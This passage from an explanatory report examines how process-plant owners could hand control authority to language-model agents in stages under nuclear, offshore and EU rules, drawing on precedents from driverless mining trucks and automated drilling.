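Norway's offshore regulator, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), also enforces rules that set goals and mostly let companies choose how to meet them. Companies must know which barriers they rely on to prevent accidents and keep those barriers sufficiently independent of one another. If Aker BP ever gave an agent authority on its Yggdrasil platforms, the company would have to show that the agent could not weaken several barriers at once. For safety systems, Havtil's guidance points to IEC 61508, a standard that fits learned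 models badly.

Nuclear regulators generally want stronger evidence before a change. A US nuclear plant may alter its equipment without the NRC's prior approval only if the change meets a set of criteria, such as not creating the possibility of a new type of accident. A plant would struggle to show that an agent controlling safety-related equipment meets these criteria, because the agent's possible failures are so hard to list.

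Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the developer of a computer-based safety system to show that it followed excellent production methods, and it also expects independent checks of the finished system. For a language model, evidence about production methods would depend on training records that the plant owner usually cannot see, and the independent checks would depend on tests that cannot establish very low failure rates.

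In 2024 the British, Canadian and US nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI. The regulators recommend considering both how much autonomy the AI has and what would happen if it failed. This supports a graded approach, in which a tool that searches maintenance records needs far less proof of safety than one that moves control rods. The principles do not include a test that would qualify a language model to move control rods.

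### Where proof runs out

The duties are clearest for the plant as a whole. Its owner must identify hazards, control them, maintain safeguards and review changes, whether a person, a conventional controller or an agent makes the decisions. There are also accepted methods for proving that a pressure trip, a relief valve or a simple clamp works.

No comparable method exists for a language model's choices. There is also no agreed way to carry evidence over from one version of a model to the next, or to decide how much risk reduction to credit to an operator who approves an agent's proposals. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems partly because the standards that companies need in order to comply were delayed.

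An owner can still make a sound safety case for some closed-loop agents today by giving the agent no credit for safety, as in the steam example. The case then relies on limits and equipment that engineers know how to assess. A supplier that wants credit for the agent itself, perhaps to justify removing an operator or a trip, needs a kind of proof that neither standards nor regulators have defined yet.

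### Who is liable?

An AI agent is not a legal person, so responsibility falls on the companies and people involved, usually starting with the plant's owner. After the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, US safety regulators fined the company more than $21 million. BP later pleaded guilty to a felony under the Clean Air Act and paid a $50 million criminal fine. An owner whose agent caused a similar accident could not avoid its duties by showing that the supplier had recommended the agent's settings.

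Suppliers can be liable too. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving that its maker was negligent. If the technology is so complex that proving a defect would be excessively difficult, a court may presume one. The directive does not cover property used only for business, so a chemical company could not use it to recover the cost of a destroyed reactor. Whether the company could recover that cost would depend mainly on its contract with the supplier.

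In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, which leaves other claims to national law. A dispute may involve the model's developer, the company that built the agent, the engineers who connected it and the owner who set its limits. To divide the blame, a court would need records of which version of the model was running, what it received, what it proposed and which safeguards changed the proposal or let it through. Owners should secure access to those records in the contract, since a cloud supplier may hold some of them and have no other duty to hand them over.

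## How can authority be handed over in stages?

A safety case for an agent needs evidence from the plant itself. An owner can gather it by giving the agent a little more authority at a time and taking some back when the results are bad.

The steam agent from the earlier safety case is a simple example. Once an hour, it sets the steam flow that heats its distillation column to between 9 and 10 tonnes an hour. A conventional controller could probably do this job as well, and it takes over whenever the agent is off. We assume the agent uses a language model, since suppliers replace these often.

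The agent could go through eight stages. In shadow mode, it runs on live data and the software records its decisions without using them. In unattended running, operators are still in the control room, but none of them has the job of watching the agent.

| Stage | What the owner learns | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulator | Whether the agent stays within its limits and handles simulated faults | Anything the simulator leaves out or gets wrong |
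| 2. Replay of past data | Whether it can interpret real records, with their gaps and past upsets | Live connections, and the effects of its decisions |
| 3. Shadow mode | Whether it keeps up with live data | The effects of its decisions |
| 4. Advisory mode | Whether operators understand its advice, and how the column responds when they follow it | The advice they reject |
| 5. Action after approval | Whether the connection, the clamps and the off switch work | Long runs of decisions that nobody checks one by one |
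| 6. Closed loop in a narrow range, with staff watching | How the column behaves when each decision builds on the last | Higher and lower steam rates |
| 7. Closed loop in a wider range | How the agent behaves near its limits and in different seasons | Whether anyone would notice a problem without watching for it |
| 8. Unattended running | Whether the alarms and the conventional controller are enough | Faults too rare to have happened yet |

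The next table gives conditions for advancing to the next stage and for returning to an earlier one. All the numbers are illustrative, and an owner would have to set different ones for a different process.

| Stage | Move on if | Move back if | Who signs to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulator | 3,000 decisions stay in range and 50 planted faults end safely | Not applicable: engineers redesign the agent | Control engineer |
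| 2. Replay | Engineers can explain every disagreement with past operators of over 0.2 tonnes an hour | The agent misreads an instrument | Control and process engineers |
| 3. Shadow mode, 3 months | 99% of decisions arrive on time and none is unsafe when simulated | One decision is unsafe | Operations manager |
| 4. Advisory mode, 6 months | Operators check 90% of the advice and none of it is unsafe, including what they reject | One recommendation is unsafe | Operations manager, after hearing from every shift |
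| 5. Action after approval, 3 months | The off switch passes every weekly test | Any change happens without approval | Plant manager, after an independent safety review |
| 6. Narrow range (9.4 to 9.6 tonnes), 6 months | The clamps correct the agent less than once a week | Pressure comes within 5% of the trip limit, or operators take over twice in a month | Plant manager, after an independent safety review |
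| 7. Wider range (9 to 10 tonnes), 12 months | The agent meets the same conditions through a summer and a winter | As in stage 6 | Plant manager, and the regulator where the law requires it |
| 8. Unattended running | No further stage | As in stage 6, or an alarm or the handover to the conventional controller fails | Plant manager renews permission yearly |

Moving an agent to the next stage requires a signature, but any operator should be able to move it back immediately. The engineers then have to find the cause of the problem before the agent regains its authority.

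The live stages add up to two and a half years. ENEOS Materials took about as long from the start of its project to formal adoption. Yokogawa introduced its controllers at Fadhili one part of the unit at a time.

### Why a good record may not carry over

In shadow mode, the agent gets no feedback from its own decisions. Suppose the liquid leaving the bottom of the column contains too much of the lighter component, and extra steam takes three hours to correct this. The operator raises the steam from 9.5 to 9.55 tonnes an hour and waits. An hour later the liquid hasn't changed, so the agent proposes 9.6. It proposes 9.6 again the next hour, because the real setting is still 9.55. The log shows two disagreements of 0.05 tonnes an hour, which look harmless.

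In closed loop, the same agent would have set 9.55, then 9.6, then 9.65 before the first increase took effect. That is three times the change the column needed, and the agent might then overcorrect in the other direction. Replay would also miss this problem. A simulator can reveal it, but only if it reproduces the delay accurately.

Advisory mode hides a different kind of error because operators reject bad recommendations before they affect the plant. An agent that makes one recommendation an hour makes about 4,400 in six months. Suppose operators reject 100 of them, including two that called for more steam on a hot day than the column's condenser could handle. The column has no trips on record because operators didn't follow that advice. In closed loop, the two recommendations could have caused two trips in six months, or about four a year. The column now trips once in ten years. Engineers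 should therefore simulate the rejected recommendations and count any resulting trips against the agent as if they had happened.

Operators can also make accepted advice look better than it was. An operator who follows the agent's advice to add steam may also increase the cooling, which the agent would not have done.

Some faults may not occur during any of the stages. A fault that occurs once in ten years on average has about a 78% chance of not occurring in the two and a half years.

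### Planted faults and start-ups

Some faults are too rare to wait for, so engineers can introduce them deliberately. In the simulator, they can jam the steam valve, block the condenser or remove half the measurements. In shadow mode, they can send the agent a false reading, such as a pressure that stays frozen for an hour, while the operators and the plant's controllers still receive the true one. This tests the live software without risk to the column.

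Once the agent is running in closed loop, planted faults have to be mild. Engineers can disconnect the agent while staff watch, to check that the conventional controller takes over smoothly, but they should not cut the cooling. Planted faults also test only for problems that somebody has thought of.

Large plants may go years between start-ups, so start-ups need their own trials. LNS Research's *Autonomous Operations*, an industry analyst's article, proposes letting the AI control the plant directly (closed loop) only in conditions that are safe and covered by its training. In unsafe conditions that the training did cover, plants could still record the AI's recommendations without acting on them.

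The steam agent could follow a similar rule and return to shadow mode for every start-up, even after years of closed-loop control in steady running. Engineers would compare its decisions with the operators' and check that the software had recognised the start-up and withdrawn the agent's access. Likewise, if the trials had never gone above 9.8 tonnes an hour, the agent's limit would stay there until engineers had tested higher rates.

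### A new model is a change to the plant

Replacing the language model changes how the column runs, even though nobody touches a pipe or valve. It therefore belongs under management of change.

Vyas and colleagues recommend fixing the exact model version and recording it with every decision. For each update, engineers replay a set of recorded fault scenarios and accept the new version only if its proposals pass the validator, since answers worded like the old ones may still be unsafe. They also advise keeping the agent's output format fixed, because an update is more likely to break the format than the reasoning, and software can easily detect a broken format.

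A new model can score higher overall and still fail scenarios that the old one passed. Suppose the old model passes 190 of 200 scenarios and the new one passes 194. The new model may have fixed eight of the ten old failures and introduced four others. Engineers need to examine those four before they approve the new model. They also need to run every scenario several times, because the model's answers vary between runs.

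How many stages to repeat should depend on the size of the change. These are illustrative rules for the steam agent:

| Change | Stages to repeat |
|---|---|
| New screen layout for operators | A short advisory trial |
| New instructions or plant documents for the agent | Simulator, replay and two weeks of shadow mode |
| New version of the same model | Simulator, replay, one month of shadow mode and one month of action after approval |
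| Model from another supplier | All of them |
| New equipment inside the column | All of them, after engineers update the simulator |

Without such rules, software can be updated faster than the risks are reviewed. When Norway's offshore safety regulator audited automated drilling on a rig called Transocean Enabler, the system had received about 300 software updates, fixes and improvements since its installation. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Report of an audit of technology development* (2021) found that risk assessments had mostly covered the software itself. For a number of the changes, the auditors could not establish how anyone had handled the operational risk, either of each change or of the changes combined.

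Running each of 300 updates in shadow mode for three months would take 75 years. An owner therefore has to combine small updates into occasional releases and refuse updates that don't benefit the plant. Urgent security fixes are harder to delay, so the agent may have to return to advisory mode while engineers test them.

Owners also need to know what has changed in a system. Australian mines put considerable effort into testing updates for driverless trucks, partly because manufacturers tell them little about the changes, according to *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024). CISA and its partners say AI suppliers that find signs a product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action should tell their customers.

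### When a supplier withdraws a model

A fixed version helps only while the supplier keeps it available. If a cloud provider withdraws the model, the owner has to move to another one whether or not it is ready.

In the example, a model from another supplier would need a year of shadow mode, advisory mode and action after approval before it could run in closed loop. If the provider gave six months' notice, the column would spend at least six months without closed-loop AI. This would cause little disruption if the conventional controller still worked and operators knew how to use it. An owner who had removed that controller or lost the staff who understood it might have to cut production or stop the column.

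The contract can require a notice period as long as the tests take. The owner can also keep a second model in shadow mode as a possible replacement, or run a downloadable model on the plant's own computers, where no supplier can switch it off. A downloaded model may stop receiving fixes, though.

### Driverless trucks in Australian mines

Mining companies have handed over authority in stages for longer than almost anyone else. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu began testing driverless trucks with Rio Tinto in 2008, and the companies agreed in 2011 to deploy 150. Thirteen years later, Komatsu delivered the 300th to Rio Tinto's mines in the Pilbara region of Western Australia, according to AlCircle's *Rio Tinto welcomes 300th Komatsu autonomous haulage truck at Pilbara operations, WA*.

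The companies limited where the trucks could go. The BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* describes a Rio Tinto mine where more than 50 driverless trucks follow set routes inside a gated zone, while the few trucks with drivers work elsewhere. Any other vehicle needs precise satellite positioning to enter the zone, and a controller must confirm by radio that the system has detected it. The driverless trucks then slow or stop to keep their distance from it. Every vehicle has a red button that can stop the system.

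Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum turned this kind of practice into official guidance in *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), which advises companies to start simple and small and build up gradually. Under the code, the system's builders, its operators and the regulator should all give formal approval. Companies should be able to trace test results to a particular version of the system, and should test again after an upgrade. The code also suggests restricted modes of operation after some minor events, much like moving the steam agent back a stage.

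Driverless trucks have a good safety record, but how good depends on the measure. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, studied 998 incidents at one mine. Trucks with drivers averaged 968 incidents per million hours, and driverless trucks averaged 866, about a tenth fewer. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite the same study as showing that the mine's overall rate of truck incidents fell by more than 90% over four years. That figure compares the mine with its own past, so other improvements may have contributed. The mine-safety magazine AMSJ reports that a BHP executive claimed 75% fewer collision incidents at the company's driverless mine than at its other mines.

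The kind of risk changed too. Pascoe and colleagues found that the most common hazard was driver awareness for trucks with drivers and road conditions for driverless ones. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues examined 53 official summaries of incidents with driverless trucks from 2010 to 2021. In 18, a vehicle with a driver got in a truck's way, and seven of those ended in a collision. In ten, a truck lost its grip on a wet road. *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash* describes one of the wet-road cases, a collision between two driverless trucks in March 2019, when the industry already had more than a decade of experience.

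Two incidents are especially relevant to a chemical plant. In one, a controller sent a truck around a turning loop that was in the control system but not marked on the ground. The truck hit a water cart, and the cart's driver had minor injuries. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* lists poor change management among the causes. The steam agent could make a similar mistake if the control system listed a bypass valve as closed when maintenance staff had opened it.

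In the other, two trucks stopped during a communications failure and workers went to drive them away. The trucks were paused only because other vehicles were nearby. When staff deactivated the last of those vehicles, the trucks drove off while the workers were boarding. Nobody was hurt. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* found that people did not clearly understand what the trucks would do in each mode. A plant can avoid this by ensuring that an agent that has given up control never resumes it by itself.

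A safeguard can also bring new risks. In May 2024, a driverless Rio Tinto train hit a broken-down train that workers had been repairing, though the workers got away in time. The miners' union says controllers sent an override command to the wrong train, according to Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision*. Australian Mining Review's *Mining giant's safety systems catastrophically failed, says industry* reports the union's claim that Rio Tinto had recently introduced that override in response to an earlier collision. Rio Tinto says its signalling, software and procedures are safe.

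The mines are a good precedent for how to organise the stages but a weaker one for how safe the result would be. A truck in trouble can usually brake and stop, while a column full of hot liquid cannot. The trucks also follow set routes, so their record is no evidence about language models. Mine operators can also gain experience faster. Rio Tinto had more than 360 driverless trucks when the BBC visited, enough to gain about a truck-year of experience every day, while the owner of a single column needs a year to gain one column-year.

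### Automated drilling

Drilling is more like running a chemical plant, because crews have to control the pressure of flammable fluids they cannot see. In February, Halliburton (2025) announced that it and the Norwegian company Sekal had drilled a well for Equinor with a closed-loop system that steered the drill and controlled the rig's equipment.

The companies say that on a later project with ExxonMobil off Guyana, they drilled the section inside the oil reservoir about 15% faster than planned and cut the time for moving drill pipe in and out of the well by about 33%. JPT's *Halliburton Reports Fully Automated Well Placement Offshore Guyana* gives no safety results. Sekal's part of the system uses a physics-based model, not a language model.

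SINTEF's *Automation and autonomous systems*, a review for the Norwegian regulator, found that automation had generally succeeded where companies introduced it gradually, in well-defined areas and together with its users. But companies that proceed this way may also be more careful in other respects.

Little is known about what goes wrong in automated drilling. *Reporting of incidents in automated systems during drilling operations* (Ottermo, Wille and colleagues, 2023) found no standard way to report incidents across companies, and no well-established rules within companies about which ones to report. It describes a case on the rig Mærsk Gallant in which a failed sensor made an automatic valve open too far, leaving the pressure in the well too low until the crew understood what was happening. A bad pressure reading could lead the steam agent to make the same kind of error.

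The Transocean Enabler audit shows how an approval process can miss the lack of a risk analysis. Equinor required the automation, a supplier tested the technology with a classification society, and the rig's owner, Transocean, was supposed to assess the risk to operations. The auditors found that Transocean had no analysis of the local operational risks of introducing the systems, and that Equinor had not checked whether Transocean's process worked. Each person who signs a plant's approval form should therefore name the evidence they have examined.

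The audit also found that workers who joined the crew after the installation had received little practical training, such as simulator sessions. An agent that passed a stage with one crew may not pass it with the next, so keeping the agent at that stage should depend on training new and temporary staff.

### Pressure to advance

Handing over authority in stages can make the last stage look like the goal. Managers may then treat every month in advisory mode as a delay and every return to an earlier stage as a failure.

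Something like this happened on Transocean Enabler, where Equinor judged Transocean partly on its speed and on how efficiently it used the automation. The auditors saw 28 indicators that timed individual tasks in minutes and seconds, and workers told them that the time pressure affected safety. Some also said that, although the crew could switch to manual control, the threshold for doing so was high.

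An owner can reduce this pressure by not setting targets for how much the agent runs, and by choosing signatories whose bonuses don't depend on the project. Operators should also routinely return the column to conventional control, perhaps for a few hours every month, so that doing it after a real problem seems less like an admission of failure.

### Stuck in advisory mode

An agent can also stay in advisory mode for years while operators ignore it. If they look at only one recommendation in ten, six months of operation provides little evidence for or against closed-loop control. The owner still pays for the software, and the agent may grow less accurate as the column changes.

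The remedy is to set a date for a decision about the agent, without guaranteeing promotion. When the six months are over, the operations manager would have to move the agent to the next stage, name the evidence that is still missing, change the agent or remove it. Operators can usually explain why they ignore the agent's advice. It may come too late or too often, or repeat what they already know.

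An agent can stay in advisory mode and still succeed if people use its advice, as they do at Evonik's plants. An owner can decide at the outset that an agent will never go further. For example, an agent that only checks paperwork before a start-up never needs access to a valve.
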